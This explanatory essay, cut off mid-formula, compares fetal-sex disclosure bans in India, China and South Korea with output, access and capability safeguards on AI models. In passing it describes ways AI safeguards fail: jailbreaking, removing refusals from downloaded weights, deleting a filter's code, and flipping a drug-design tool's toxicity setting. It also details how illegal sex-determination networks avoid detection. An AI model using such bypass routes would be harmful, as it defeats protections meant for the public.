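# Restricting what a system may disclose versus restricting what it can do: fetal-sex disclosure bans and AI safeguards

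## Three places to put a restriction

In a dual-use technology such as obstetric ultrasound, the same operation serves both helpful and harmful purposes. A scan lets a doctor check how a fetus is growing, and from about the middle of pregnancy the same image usually shows its sex. Where many families want sons, some parents have used that knowledge to end pregnancies with girls. In response, India, China and South Korea banned telling parents the sex of a fetus but kept ultrasound in ordinary medical use.

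Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face the same kind of problem. An AI model that finds flaws in software can help the owner repair them or an intruder exploit them. In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic gave about 150 organisations an early version of a model with this ability, and TechSpot reported that they had since found more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems. When Anthropic launched the successor in June 2026, it acknowledged that queries useful to security professionals could be dangerous if malicious actors could send them too.

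### Output, access and capability restrictions

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) sorts measures on AI models by whether they change which models developers produce, who gets access to them, or what users may do with them. The same division works for medical equipment.

An output restriction leaves a capability in place but forbids or blocks certain results of using it. In medicine, a disclosure ban lets a sonographer scan a patient but not find out or reveal the sex of the fetus. In AI, an output safeguard uses training or filtering to stop a model from giving certain answers it could give. Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale in June 2026 with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests. They pass most questions on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level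 model for general use* (2026), the older model lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

An access restriction limits who may use a capability. *Is banning sex-selection the best approach for reducing prenatal discrimination?* (Das Gupta, 2017) describes India's requirement that ultrasound equipment be registered. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. At launch, only a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers could use it.

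A capability restriction keeps a system from having a capability, or removes one it already has. ITPro reported that Anthropic, while training an earlier model, Opus 4.7, experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" its skill at cyberattacks. The medical counterpart would be a scanner that could not produce an image of the fetal genitals. Das Gupta's summary of the Indian, Chinese and South Korean laws mentions no such requirement. Such a scanner would also fail some patients in India, where the law allows doctors to determine fetal sex when a family risks passing on a sex-linked genetic disease.

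Each kind of restriction has a weak point. Under a disclosure ban, sonographers can still see the sex of the fetus, so the law depends on them staying silent at every scan. A licensing rule depends on the judgement of whoever grants the licences, and on users not sharing the tool. Removing a capability means nobody has to police users, but legitimate users lose it too.

Real regimes mix the three. India combines its disclosure ban with the registration of machines. Anthropic used all three for Claude Opus 5, a cheaper model released in July 2026. The company kept cybersecurity tasks out of the training. It also blocked certain outputs, including penetration testing and writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs*. Anthropic let all users search source code for flaws, because defenders commonly do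 this, but still blocked searching compiled programs, which is more typical of attackers. Vetted organisations could get looser limits through a verification programme, which Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes as open to teams working on systems they have authority to protect.

The missing training seems to have had an uneven effect. Quartz (2026) reported that in Anthropic's own tests, Opus 5 found software flaws 79.4% of the time, against 80% for Mythos 5, but turned them into working exploits in only 4 challenges, against 13 for Mythos 5. The two models differ in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to the training decision alone. But the results show that a model can become good at finding flaws through general improvement, without specific practice.

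### Language models and their weights

Fable 5 and its relatives are language models, programs that take a piece of text and calculate how likely each possible word, or fragment of a word, is to come next. They produce answers, essays and computer code by choosing a fragment, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. The calculation uses a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights. Developers set the weights by training, which means running the program over an enormous collection of text and gradually adjusting the numbers so that the predictions improve. Predicting the text of a chemistry textbook well requires some information about chemistry, so the weights come to encode much of the subject. This information is spread across the weights, so an engineer cannot simply look up a dangerous fact and delete it.

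A second stage of training, fine-tuning, shapes how the model responds. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic first trained Opus 5 on public and proprietary data, then fine-tuned it to follow values set out in the company's written constitution. Fine-tuning can make a refusal the most likely response to a dangerous question while leaving most of what the model learned earlier intact.

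Two observations support this account. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues point out in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that small teams with access to a model's weights can remove such safeguards cheaply, and that people without the weights can get past many of them by jailbreaking, or wording a prompt so that the safeguard fails. Neither method would recover knowledge that the fine-tuning had erased. Output safeguards therefore work best when the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and users can only send requests. Anderljung and Hazell note that users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, a downloadable image generator, could switch off its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

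### The Misuse Chain and the Misuse-Use Tradeoff

Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes, which excludes accidents and incompetence. Their Misuse Chain begins when someone acquires the necessary capabilities, which usually include things other than AI. For example, a person who designs a toxin with a model still needs ingredients and a way to make it. The misuse then causes harm, and afterwards others can respond, for instance by prosecuting the culprit. Society can intervene by modifying capabilities, mitigating the harm or improving the response. Sex selection follows a similar chain, in which parents need both the scan result and an abortion. A disclosure ban tries to withhold the scan result.

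Anderljung and Hazell use "restrictions on capabilities" to cover output filters, checks on users and changes to training, all of which belong to the first stage of the chain. They regard intervention at this stage as blunt because it comes before anyone can see what the user will do. For example, a question about how to hack a network may come from a criminal or from the person whose job is to secure it. Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer later interventions because these can take account of more facts.

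Almost any measure against misuse also hinders some legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and express it as a product:

Misuse-Use Tradeoff = Value Ratio × Targetedness Ratio

The Value Ratio compares the total harm of the misuses with the total benefit of the uses. It equals the number of misuses divided by the number of uses, multiplied by the average harm of a misuse divided by the average benefit of a use. The Targetedness Ratio describes the intervention. Its first factor is the share of misuses that the intervention catches, divided by the share of legitimate uses that it catches by mistake (the false positives). Its second factor is the average effect on the misuses it catches, divided by the average effect on the uses it catches. A higher product makes a stronger case for intervening. (At one point the paper's prose defines the Targetedness Ratio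 the other way up, but the equation and the rest of the argument treat a high value as good.)

To see how the formula works, suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests and a million harmless ones, and the average misuse does 5,000 times as much harm as the average use does good. The Value Ratio is 0.5. A filter that stops 90% of the harmful requests and 3% of the harmless ones has a first factor of 30. If every blocked user gives up, the second factor is 1 and the product is 15, so the harm prevented is 15 times the benefit lost. If four in five blocked misusers get the answer elsewhere, the product falls to 3. Their move elsewhere is an example of displacement, in which a forbidden activity shifts to people, places or times that a rule does not cover. The filter's record of blocked requests does not show it. Handing blocked questions to a weaker model, as Anthropic does, raises the product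 because harmless users who trigger the filter still get an answer.

Anderljung and Hazell give three conditions that strengthen the case for restricting capabilities. The first is that interventions at later stages are not enough. For example, states try to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons because defence against them is difficult and retaliation risks escalation. The second is that the harm is great, either in absolute terms or relative to the benefit. They cite DeepNude, an application that removed clothing from pictures of people, as a capability that it would be better not to have. The third is that the measure has little effect on legitimate use. Marking a model's output so that others can trace it meets this condition. So does investigating users who repeatedly request suspicious material, whereas a filter would have to judge each request alone.

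Toxin design meets the first two conditions. In 2021 two researchers reversed the setting that penalised toxicity in MegaSyn, a program for discovering drugs. Within hours, on a 2015 laptop, it had listed more than 40,000 toxic molecules, some of which it predicted would be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Anderljung and Hazell suggest offering such programs only through a controlled interface, with a filter on highly toxic results and an approval process for researchers who need them. But the researchers had built MegaSyn from public data and software, so a determined person could build another. Anderljung and Hazell concede this, and expect controls on chemical ingredients and on companies that synthesise molecules to matter more. For spear phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to one victim), they place most of their hope in protecting the recipients, because a filter can hardly distinguish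 a fraudulent email from a marketing email.

Bernardi and colleagues, with Anderljung as senior author, refined the chain a year later. They split the capability stage into development, when a capability comes into existence, and diffusion, when it reaches users. They also divided what follows into use, initial harm and eventual impact, and assigned a kind of adaptation to each. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or more costly, defence keeps the use from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. In their scheme, training a model to refuse is a development measure, while vetting users or withdrawing their access is a diffusion measure.

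Their main addition is that restrictions on capabilities become harder to sustain over time. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the cost. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computation than GPT-3. As the number of developers grows, so does the chance that one of them releases a comparable model without safeguards. Bernardi and colleagues still want restrictions on capabilities, but they expect societies to depend more and more on adaptation. Their argument is strongest for a fixed level of ability. As they acknowledge, restrictions on whichever models are the most advanced at a given moment may remain feasible for longer.

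### The sex ratio at birth

Anderljung and Hazell left measuring the actual tradeoffs to future research. The effect on misuse is the hardest to observe, since people who evade a rule seldom report it. Sex selection is unusual because it shows up in the numbers of boys and girls born.

The sex ratio at birth is the number of boys born per 100 girls. Without sex selection it is about 105, with a normal range of roughly 103 to 107, according to Our World in Data's *Gender Ratio* (2019). Conception produces equal numbers of males and females, but slightly more female fetuses miscarry over a whole pregnancy. The natural ratio also varies by region. *Systematic assessment of the sex ratio at birth for all countries* (Chao, Gerland and colleagues, 2019) estimated it at 103.1 in sub-Saharan Africa and 106.3 in eastern Asia. A ratio of 107 is therefore weak evidence of sex selection, but 120, about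 the level in China in the 2000s, is far outside the natural range.

Indian sources often give the sex ratio as girls per 1,000 boys, which equals 100,000 divided by the number of boys per 100 girls. A ratio of 105 boys per 100 girls is therefore 952 girls per 1,000 boys, and 120 is 833. As the imbalance worsens, the number of girls per 1,000 boys falls and the number of boys per 100 girls rises. *Banning sex-selective abortion has unintended effects on the health and education* (Sharma, 2023) reports that India's child sex ratio fell from 964 girls per 1,000 boys in 1971 to 914 in 2011, or from about 104 boys per 100 girls to about 109. These figures count living children, so deaths after birth also affect them.

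Chao and colleagues attribute the imbalances to sex-selective abortion, which they trace to a combination of son preference, access to prenatal sex determination, and falling fertility. Son preference alone does not raise the sex ratio at birth. Parents who keep having children until they have a boy will have larger families, but each birth still has about the same chance of being a boy. Ultrasound and abortion together let parents end a pregnancy because the fetus is female. Smaller families added to the pressure to do this, because fewer couples would have a son by chance. At the natural ratio, almost one in four couples with two children has no son, compared with about one in eighteen couples with four. In South Korea, the average number of children per woman fell from more than four in 1970 to below two by the 1990s.

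The ratio of boys to girls at birth rose in China and South Korea in the 1980s, when prenatal sex detection became widely available. It rose most among later children, as one would expect if parents left the sex of their first children to chance and intervened only when they still had no son. By the early 1990s, South Korea recorded more than 200 boys per 100 girls among third-born children. At one large hospital in Delhi, families that already had two daughters had only 178 girls per 1,000 boys at the next birth. The economist Emily Oster proposed that hepatitis B infection explained much of Asia's surplus of males, but she withdrew the idea after a study of 67,000 people in China found no link between infection and the sex of their children.

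Demographers can also turn the ratio into a number of missing girls. *Calculating Missing Female Births*, a note on the website of the demographer Fengqing Chao, uses an example of 100 births, with 54.5 boys and 45.5 girls. At a natural ratio of 106 boys per 100 girls, 54.5 boys should come with 51.4 girls, so about 6 girls are missing. If the total is instead held at 100 births, 48.5 should be girls, so only about 3 are missing. The choice of method probably explains why two versions of the same study's abstract give different totals for 12 countries between 1970 and 2017. The version by Chao and colleagues in an economics database gives 23.1 million missing female births, while the one on Chao's website gives 45.0 million. The second figure is 1.95 times the first, which is almost exactly the ratio between the results of the two methods.

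## How the ultrasound laws work: rules on telling and rules on machines

India's ban on disclosing fetal sex is one part of a longer law, which Parliament passed in September 1994 and which took effect on 1 January 1996. The *Pre-natal Diagnostic Techniques (Regulation and Prevention of Misuse) Amendment Act, 2002* added a ban on choosing a child's sex before conception. The amended law, the *Pre-Conception & Pre-Natal Diagnostic Techniques Act, 1994* (the PCPNDT Act), covers what medical staff may say, what they may look for, who may own a scanner and what a clinic must record after every scan.

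### What India forbids, and to whom

Section 5 of the Act forbids anyone to tell the pregnant woman, her relatives or any other person the sex of the fetus "by words, signs or in any other manner". Section 6 forbids using ultrasound or any other prenatal technique for the purpose of finding out the sex. Sonographers often see the sex without looking for it, because they judge growth partly by the length of the thigh bone, which lies close to the genitals. In South First's *When ultrasounds go 8K, India’s sex-selection ban faces new test* (2026), the radiologist Mohammed Zeeshan Ali explains that the probe sometimes comes near the genitals during this measurement, so he keeps them out of the printed images that patients take home. Under the Act's wording, a doctor who notices the sex in this way commits no offence until he or she tells someone, because finding out the sex was not the purpose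 of the scan.

The Act also limits the reasons for testing. It allows prenatal diagnosis only to detect certain conditions, such as chromosomal abnormalities, inherited blood disorders and sex-linked diseases, and only if the patient meets a requirement such as being over 35 or having had two or more miscarriages. A strict reading would rule out most routine scans, but the official scan form lists 23 acceptable reasons for an ultrasound, including estimating the age of the pregnancy and checking the position of the fetus.

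Doctors, clinic owners and employees who break the Act face up to three years in prison and a fine of up to 10,000 rupees (just over 100 US dollars). A repeat conviction carries up to five years and 50,000 rupees. For most doctors, losing their licence is the greater threat. The state medical council can suspend a doctor as soon as a court frames charges, before any verdict. A first conviction removes the doctor from the medical register for five years, and a second does so permanently.

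Relatives who seek a scan to learn the sex also face up to three years in prison, and their maximum fine is 50,000 rupees, five times the doctor's. The Act exempts a pregnant woman whose family compelled her to have the test, and courts must presume that her husband or another relative did so unless someone proves otherwise. This lets women report illegal scans with less fear of prosecution, though the presumption also benefits a woman who wanted the test herself.

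### Registered machines and Form F

A ban on disclosing fetal sex is hard to enforce alone, because the offence may be a single sentence between two people who both want to keep it secret. Machines and premises are easier to count, so the Act adds an access restriction to the output restriction. No clinic may carry out prenatal diagnosis without registering, and nobody may sell a scanner capable of detecting fetal sex to an unregistered buyer. A vehicle with a scanner in it counts as a clinic. India had 59,836 registered facilities by December 2017, according to a reply to the Parliament of India.

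Clinics must also fill in a record called Form F for every ultrasound on a pregnant woman. Justice Sanjay Karol (2026) reproduced the form in full in *Dr. Ramesh v. State of Maharashtra & Anr*. The form requires the patient's name and address, the ages of her living sons and daughters, the name of the doctor who referred her, the medical reason for the scan, the result, and the name of whoever received the result. The questions about children can help investigators spot families with daughters and no son. The patient signs a declaration that she does not want to know the sex. The doctor declares having "neither detected nor disclosed" it. The doctor's declaration goes further than section 6, because a doctor who has glimpsed the sex by accident cannot truthfully sign it.

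Under the Act, any gap or error in this record counts as a breach of section 5 or 6 unless the person who performed the scan proves otherwise. A doctor who leaves a box blank can therefore face the same prison term as one who tells a family that the fetus is a girl. The Federation of Obstetric and Gynaecological Societies of India challenged this rule, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 2019. In the passage that Karol quotes, the court called poor record-keeping "not just a clerical error" and observed that records are often the only way to check that a clinic is not determining sex. The court described the problem fairly, but record-keeping is a limited remedy because a form cannot show what a doctor whispered to a family, and a clinic that sells such information has good reason to keep its forms in perfect order.

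Bodies called Appropriate Authorities enforce these rules. State governments appoint them for all or part of a state, and in a district the chief administrator or the senior government doctor often holds the role. An authority grants and cancels registrations, investigates complaints, summons witnesses and issues search warrants. If it has reason to believe someone has committed an offence, it can enter a clinic at any reasonable time, examine the records, and seize and seal equipment.

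A case from Sitarganj, a town in northern India, shows how enforcement usually proceeds and how long it can take. In *Dr. Kriti Singh Bisht & Another vs District Magistrate & Others* (2026), Justice Manoj Kumar Tiwari recounts that officers inspected a registered ultrasound clinic and found irregularities. The authority demanded an explanation in September 2018, an advisory committee met in November, and the district magistrate cancelled the registration in February 2019. The owners went to court that year. When the case came up on 28 November 2026, nobody appeared for them. Even without the cancellation, the registration would have expired in January 2022.

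### South Korea's rule of 1987 and China's of 1994

South Korea's rule was much shorter. A 1987 amendment to the Medical Service Act forbade medical personnel to examine a pregnant woman in order to learn the sex of the fetus, or to tell her, her family or anyone else what an examination had revealed. The rule applied to medical personnel, not to the parents who asked, and it did not control who could buy a scanner, so it was close to a pure output restriction. At first doctors mainly risked their licences. After the legislature toughened the law in 1994, they also risked up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 10 million won, then about 12,500 US dollars. The rule lasted until the country's Constitutional Court dismantled it.

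China's health authorities had issued notices against fetal sex tests since the 1980s. The Law on Maternal and Infant Health Care, adopted in October 1994, put the ban into statute, with an exception for medical need. Its sanctions were administrative, with staff who broke the ban facing disciplinary measures and, in serious cases, the loss of their right to practise.

Later Chinese rules covered more of the steps between a scan and an abortion. The Population and Family Planning Law of 2001 banned sex-selective abortion as well as sex determination, and introduced fines of up to six times the illegal earnings. Ministerial rules that took effect in 2003, and stricter ones in 2016, required a panel of at least three specialists to approve any sex test for medical reasons. The 2016 rules also banned intermediaries from recruiting pregnant women for tests, and required sellers of ultrasound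 machines to check that buyers were qualified. Meanwhile, local officials had been monitoring second pregnancies. But in 2006 China's legislature dropped a proposal to make fetal sex tests a crime in themselves, so China's penalties for medical staff remained lighter on paper than India's.

The three countries began with nearly the same prohibition on medical staff, and India and China added controls on machines. China also made sex-selective abortion itself unlawful, whereas India's law concentrates on the test and leaves abortion to a separate statute that permits it on fairly broad grounds. If an Indian family learns the sex and asks for an abortion on some other ground, the doctor may have no way to tell why they want it.

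### Decoys, informers and recording devices

Inspectors who visit a clinic can find a missing form or an unregistered machine. To prove that someone disclosed the sex of a fetus, they usually need a witness, so many authorities send a decoy. Typically, a pregnant woman asks for the illegal test while officials wait nearby. In 2017 the magistrate of Bulandshahr district, in the state of Uttar Pradesh, received a secret tip that a hospital was determining fetal sex. He appointed a local official to run a decoy operation, and a raid followed.

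Some states pay for information; Rajasthan, for example, divides a cash reward among the informer, the pregnant woman who acts as a decoy and the person who accompanies her. Kolhapur, a district in Maharashtra, required clinics to attach a device called the "silent observer" to their scanners. It stores the images from each scan so that officials can compare them with the forms the clinic filed. Radiologists objected on privacy grounds, but the Bombay High Court upheld the requirement in 2011. The device can reveal a scan that the clinic never reported, or one that lingers on the genitals for no medical reason, but it does not record what the doctor tells the family afterwards.

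The Bulandshahr case reached the Supreme Court as a dispute over who may investigate, after high courts had disagreed for years about whether the police could. In August 2026 Justice Karol held in *State of Uttar Pradesh and Another v. Brij Pal Singh and Another* (2026) that the Appropriate Authority must lead and that the police may assist only when it asks them to. He relied on the text of the Act, the medical knowledge such cases require and the need to protect doctors from harassment. The government had argued for a larger police role and, according to RawLaw's *Supreme Court Bars Police-Led PCPNDT Investigations* (2026), warned that excluding the police could create "backdoor immunity" where the same conduct was also a serious general crime. The court responded by leaving offences under the ordinary criminal law to the police. It had a weaker answer to the Madras High Court's concern,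 raised in 2022, that the Appropriate Authority has no power of arrest and so cannot stop a person from going on to the next illegal scan.

The courts have also limited how the authorities enforce the law. In February 2026 the Supreme Court considered a sting operation that a government doctor, one member of a district authority, had authorised alone. According to The Lawgist's *Supreme Court on Illegal Sting Operation under PCPNDT Act* (2026), the judges required the members to authorise a search collectively. JurisHour adds that they called the power to search drastic. Such procedural rules protect honest clinics, but they also give guilty ones more grounds to contest a case.

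### Cases and convictions

The health ministry collects figures from the states and reports cumulative totals to parliament. The two sets below come from the December 2017 reply and a minister's reply to the Rajya Sabha (2020), the upper house.

| Total since the Act took effect | December 2017 | March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Court cases filed | 3,986 | 4,641 |
| Cases pending | 2,713 | 3,107 |
| Cases finished | 1,273 | 1,534 |
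| Convictions | 449 | 607 |

By March 2020, courts had recorded about 40 convictions for every 100 finished cases, although one case can involve several defendants. Medical councils had suspended the licences of 142 doctors. Doctors whose cases reached a verdict therefore faced a real possibility of punishment, but few cases reached one. The 2017 totals, which cover 22 years, amount to one case for every 15 registered facilities and one conviction for every 133. Between the 2017 count and March 2020, the courts finished 261 cases. At that pace, they would need about 27 years to clear the backlog, even with no new cases.

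Later figures are less complete. Medical Dialogues' *Altogether 425 court cases registered in last three years under PCPNDT Act* (2023) reports that officials had by then sealed and seized 3,521 ultrasound machines, up from 2,007 in December 2017. Deccan Herald's *States yet to fully enact 1994 act banning foetus sex determination* gives 617 convictions in 25 years, but from only 3,158 cases. That may be the number of pending cases, since 3,107 were pending in 2020. The same article cites a parliamentary committee that found the national inspection body's monitoring inadequate and noted that many states still had no online system for registrations and records.

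State figures show that inspections rarely lead to court. An earlier ministerial reply, also covered by Medical Dialogues, listed 145,918 inspections in Maharashtra, more than in any other state. Srivastava reports in *Maharashtra Files 625 PCPNDT Cases Since 2001, Secures 127 Convictions* that the state filed 625 cases between 2001 and February 2025. That is at most one case for every 230 inspections, which could reflect widespread compliance or inspections that mainly check paperwork.

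Prosecutions for the central offence, communicating the sex of a fetus, are rarer still. Kshatriya (2026), in *Gujarat accounts for 15.2 pc of India's foetal sex communication cases*, counted 184 cases across India from 2023 to 2025. Gujarat had four in 2023, 19 in 2024 and five in 2025. Swings this large are more likely to reflect changes in enforcement than changes in how many doctors disclosed the sex. India has more than 20 million births a year, so the case count is almost useless for estimating the leakage rate, the share of attempts to learn the sex that succeed.

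In June 2026 the Supreme Court nevertheless firmly supported keeping the law strict. Karol wrote in the *Dr. Ramesh* judgment that the "strict enforcement of welfare-oriented legislation" such as the PCPNDT Act would remain essential until attitudes towards women changed. He acknowledged that the national sex ratio at birth had improved from 896 girls per 1,000 boys in 2015–17 to 918 in 2022–24 (from about 112 boys per 100 girls to 109). But he described the progress as uneven and said sex selection continued out of sight, in a phrase that Yadav used for the headline of *Sex selection practices persist behind the curtains*. He credited the improvement in Haryana and Punjab to both the regulations and public-awareness measures, without separating their effects. In November 2026 the court closed a petition that the Voluntary Health Association of Punjab had filed in 2006 to demand better enforcement.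 *Supreme Court Disposes Of 2006 Plea Seeking Better Implementation Of PC&PNDT Act* (Anjum, 2026) reported that the court did so because of the amendments made since then.

### The search-engine orders

Section 22 of the Act bans advertising for sex determination or sex selection. It defines advertisements broadly, including wall paintings, smoke and anything on the internet. A breach carries up to three years in prison. Officials can also interpret images broadly. In August 2026 the government of Rajasthan suspended nine registrations held by a fertility hospital in Jaipur after a newspaper advertisement showed a fetus in blue, a colour commonly associated with boys. IANS's *Nine ART, surrogacy registrations suspended over alleged sex-selection violation* (2026) reported that the government acted under a separate law on fertility treatment.

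In 2008 the public-health activist Sabu Mathew George asked the Supreme Court to apply the advertising ban to Google, Yahoo and Microsoft, whose search engines carried advertisements for sex-selection services. The case, *Sabu Mathew George v. Union of India*, extended the law from people who know the sex of a fetus to companies that only help users find such people. The companies argued that they could remove pages if the government gave them the addresses, but could not be expected to find every offending page.

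The court did not find that sufficient. In September 2016 the government told the court that the companies had agreed to block advertisements automatically for about 40 search phrases, such as "gender selection kits". In November the court ordered the government to set up an agency where anyone could report an offending advertisement, and gave the companies 36 hours after notice to remove it. In February 2017 it also required each company to appoint its own experts to look for illegal material without waiting for a complaint.

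A list of phrases cannot distinguish a couple who want a son from a student writing about sex selection. The court clarified in April 2017 that its orders covered only material that violated section 22 and that users remained free to search for other information. The companies therefore had to judge content as well as match words. The court closed the case in December 2017 and left the companies and a government committee to work out the technical details. Even perfect blocking would leave the clinics with their scanners, though it would make sellers harder to find for families who did not already know one.

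### The cost to medicine

The controls on machines apply to everyone who scans pregnant women, including those who would never disclose a fetus's sex. K Prabhakar Reddy, a past president of the Indian Radiology and Imaging Association, told South First that approval for new equipment can take three to four months and that many radiologists find the monthly forms cumbersome. Since 2012, doctors have been able to register to perform ultrasound at no more than two clinics in a district. Where few doctors know how to scan, this leaves patients with fewer places to go.

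Portable scanners face the tightest rules. A doctor could carry one between remote villages, but someone selling illegal scans could also use one in a house or a car and leave before an inspector arrived. Rules introduced in 2012 allow portable machines only for inpatients at the premises where the machine is registered, or in a mobile medical unit that also offers other health services. A rural doctor therefore cannot simply take a scanner to a woman with bleeding or a suspected ectopic pregnancy. The woman must travel to a registered clinic, which delays her diagnosis. It is unknown how many diagnoses the rules delay, and a shortage of trained staff would delay many of them anyway.

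Prosecutions over paperwork can also burden doctors for years. In the *Dr. Ramesh* case, officials searched a sonography centre in Maharashtra in 2016, suspended it and seized the machine. The doctor said that the blanks and errors in his forms were inadvertent and that hospital staff were responsible for record-keeping. He later recovered the machine and the registration, but when the Supreme Court rejected his appeal in June 2026, ten years after the search, it was still deciding only whether the case could go to trial. Liability has some limits. The Punjab and Haryana High Court ruled in July 2026 that the state could not prosecute a doctor merely because a diagnostic centre had kept his name on its panel after he left, according to *Can't Prosecute Doctor For Illegal Sex Determination Merely Because His Name Remained* (Chishti, 2026).

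In 2026 the debate has moved to AI. Software that turns blurred ultrasound images into lifelike portraits of the fetus is legal in India, provided it focuses on the face and upper body and leaves out the genitals. This is the closest the Indian regime comes to a scanner that cannot show fetal sex, although South First points out that the underlying models may still be able to show it. AI that diagnoses from ultrasound is not allowed. Bharadwaj KSS, whose company Endimension Technology makes AI for X-rays and other scans, said regulators clearly refused when he asked about ultrasound. Elsewhere, such systems help doctors detect fetal abnormalities and guide less experienced operators. Rural clinics would benefit most from that guidance.

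Bharadwaj compares the software to a doctor who knows the sex and does not disclose it. He argues that a program "simply will not" give an output it has not been trained or permitted to give. This conflates a capability restriction (the program is not trained to give the output) with an output safeguard (it is not permitted to). Foreign scans often come with the sex labelled, and Bharadwaj acknowledges that AI trained on such data may be able to identify the sex.

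South First attributes the stricter treatment of AI to scale, since one trained system would process thousands of scans in the same way. The user's skill seems at least as important. A diagnostic program adds little to what a trained sonographer could already disclose, but it could enable someone who cannot read a scan to disclose fetal sex illegally. That risk is a good reason to test what these systems reveal and control who may use them. It is a weaker reason to keep them from registered radiologists, who can already legally view the scans.

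Reddy proposes better monitoring in place of blanket restrictions, quicker approvals, and penalties proportionate to the offence. He does not want to lift the ban on disclosure, and his association supports strict adherence to the Act. Defenders of the present rules reply that inspectors can check little besides records and registered machines, so any relaxation would help clinics that break the law as well as those that obey it. Reddy's complaint about proportion is compatible with that defence. The Act now requires the doctor to disprove the offence, but a court could instead treat a missing form as grounds for a closer investigation and reserve prison for doctors when evidence shows that they determined or disclosed the sex.

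## How the forbidden answer is sold

A sonographer in a registered clinic can break the law alone by telling a patient the sex of her fetus. Many of the sales that Indian officials uncover involve more people, because the seller has to find families, hide a scanner, collect the money and often arrange an abortion. The family may meet only one or two of these people before the scan.

### From the recruiter to the abortion

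In October 2026 officials from Bagalkot, a district in the southern state of Karnataka, followed one network across the border into Maharashtra. Nair reports in *Karnataka* that the case began with a Facebook video that allegedly showed someone carrying abortion equipment and pills outside a woman's house. Health officials knew the woman from two earlier cases, one over a 2024 abortion after which the patient died. When they questioned her on 5 October, she said that pregnant women from Karnataka were going to a village in Maharashtra for illegal scans, and that she had taken some of them there herself.

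Three officials travelled with her to the village, about 120 kilometres from Bagalkot. One posed as a pregnant woman and the others as her mother and sister-in-law. A local man told them the scans took place at a farmhouse. His mother allegedly demanded payment and said the machine was at another woman's house in a different village. There the officials found people preparing a scan and seized the portable ultrasound machine. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Officials Bust Alleged Foetal Sex Determination Racket in Maharashtra* (2026), women allegedly also went to the area for abortions. The recruiter, the contact and the scanner were in three different places, so an inspector who found one would have learned little about the others.

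Recruiters look for families who have daughters and no son. In *Online tech sales fuel sex-selective abortions in India*, Mishra and Jain (2026) describe a woman in Rajasthan, whom they call Manisha, who acted as a decoy in 2023. Her first child was a girl, and she was two and a half months pregnant when an agent offered her a discounted test. Her husband agreed to pay 10,000 rupees. A radiologist scanned her in the back of a van in the desert, told her the fetus was a girl and asked whether she wanted an abortion on the spot. The police arrested the radiologist and his accomplices.

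Other recruiters rely on acquaintances. The News Minute's *A sex detection and abortion racket spanning Chennai to Mysuru busted* reports that police suspected the wife of one of the accused had reached women in several cities through friends and relatives. This is safer for the seller because a woman found through friends or relatives is less likely than a stranger to be a decoy.

The operator may be a qualified radiologist, a doctor with other training or an impostor. In registered centres, operators often give the answer in code. Mishra and Jain describe a woman from Uttar Pradesh whose husband and in-laws took her for what they called a routine check-up. The doctor told her to pray for a report in blue ink rather than red, and after the scan congratulated her because the pen was blue, which meant a boy. The family paid 25,000 rupees for the answer. In Maharashtra, a doctor wrote "100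 per cent" on the hand of an activist posing as a client, which meant a boy; any lower mark would have meant a girl. The law forbids disclosure by signs as well as words, but a prosecutor has to prove what the sign meant.

Agents often want money before they reveal where the scan will happen. Newswav's *Gurugram Health Department busts sex determination racket in UP* reports that in June 2026 an agent took an advance online from a decoy and only then arranged her journey from New Delhi to Bijnor, in Uttar Pradesh. Several people also share the fee. Medical Dialogues' *Illegal Sonography Machine Racket Selling for Rs 10 lakh busted in Jaipur* mentions a guesthouse case in which a radiologist charged 15,000 rupees and paid a nurse 7,000.

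The last step is the abortion, which some networks sell separately and others as part of a package. A gang working from a jaggery (raw sugar) unit in Mandya, Karnataka, charged separately for the test and the abortion, according to South First's *Police arrest 4 as foetal sex-determination racket operating from Mandya sugar factory* (2023). Lokmat Times reports that an operation at a farmhouse near Mysuru, where police arrested five people in October 2025, charged a single price for both. Some of the doctors involved are senior. *Former civil surgeon arrested in Kolhapur for alleged illegal abortion racket* (De Sarkar, 2026) reports that a former head of a district's government health services allegedly admitted to between 200 and 250 illegal abortions.

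### Prices and penalties

Most of the published prices are asking prices, because they come from decoy operations and police statements. The 2018 figure is from an Associated Press (2018) report on a doctor selling scans from a sedan in a forest outside Delhi. The Kolhapur figure is from Medical Dialogues' *Illegal sex determination racket busted in Kolhapur; Homoeopathy doctor, agent arrested*.

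| Place | Price in rupees | What it bought | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near Delhi, 2018 | 30,000 | Test | Associated Press |
| Rajasthan, 2023 | 10,000 | Test, at a discount | Mishra and Jain |
| Mandya, 2023 | 15,000–20,000 | Test | South First |
| Mandya, 2023 | 20,000–25,000 | Abortion | South First |
| Mysuru, 2025 | 25,000–35,000 | Test and abortion | Lokmat Times |
| Gurugram to Bijnor, 2026 | 25,000–40,000 | Test | Newswav |
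| Kolhapur, undated | 22,000 | Test | Medical Dialogues |

Varsha Deshpande, a lawyer who has exposed many such operations, told Mishra and Jain that a test can cost as little as 5,000 rupees in rural areas and as much as 200,000 in cities.

A simple model helps to explain these prices. Let *p* be the price of the answer, *c* the cost of performing the scan, *q* the chance that a single sale leads to punishment, and *L* the loss that punishment would bring. A provider who cares only about money sells when

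*p* > *c* + *qL*

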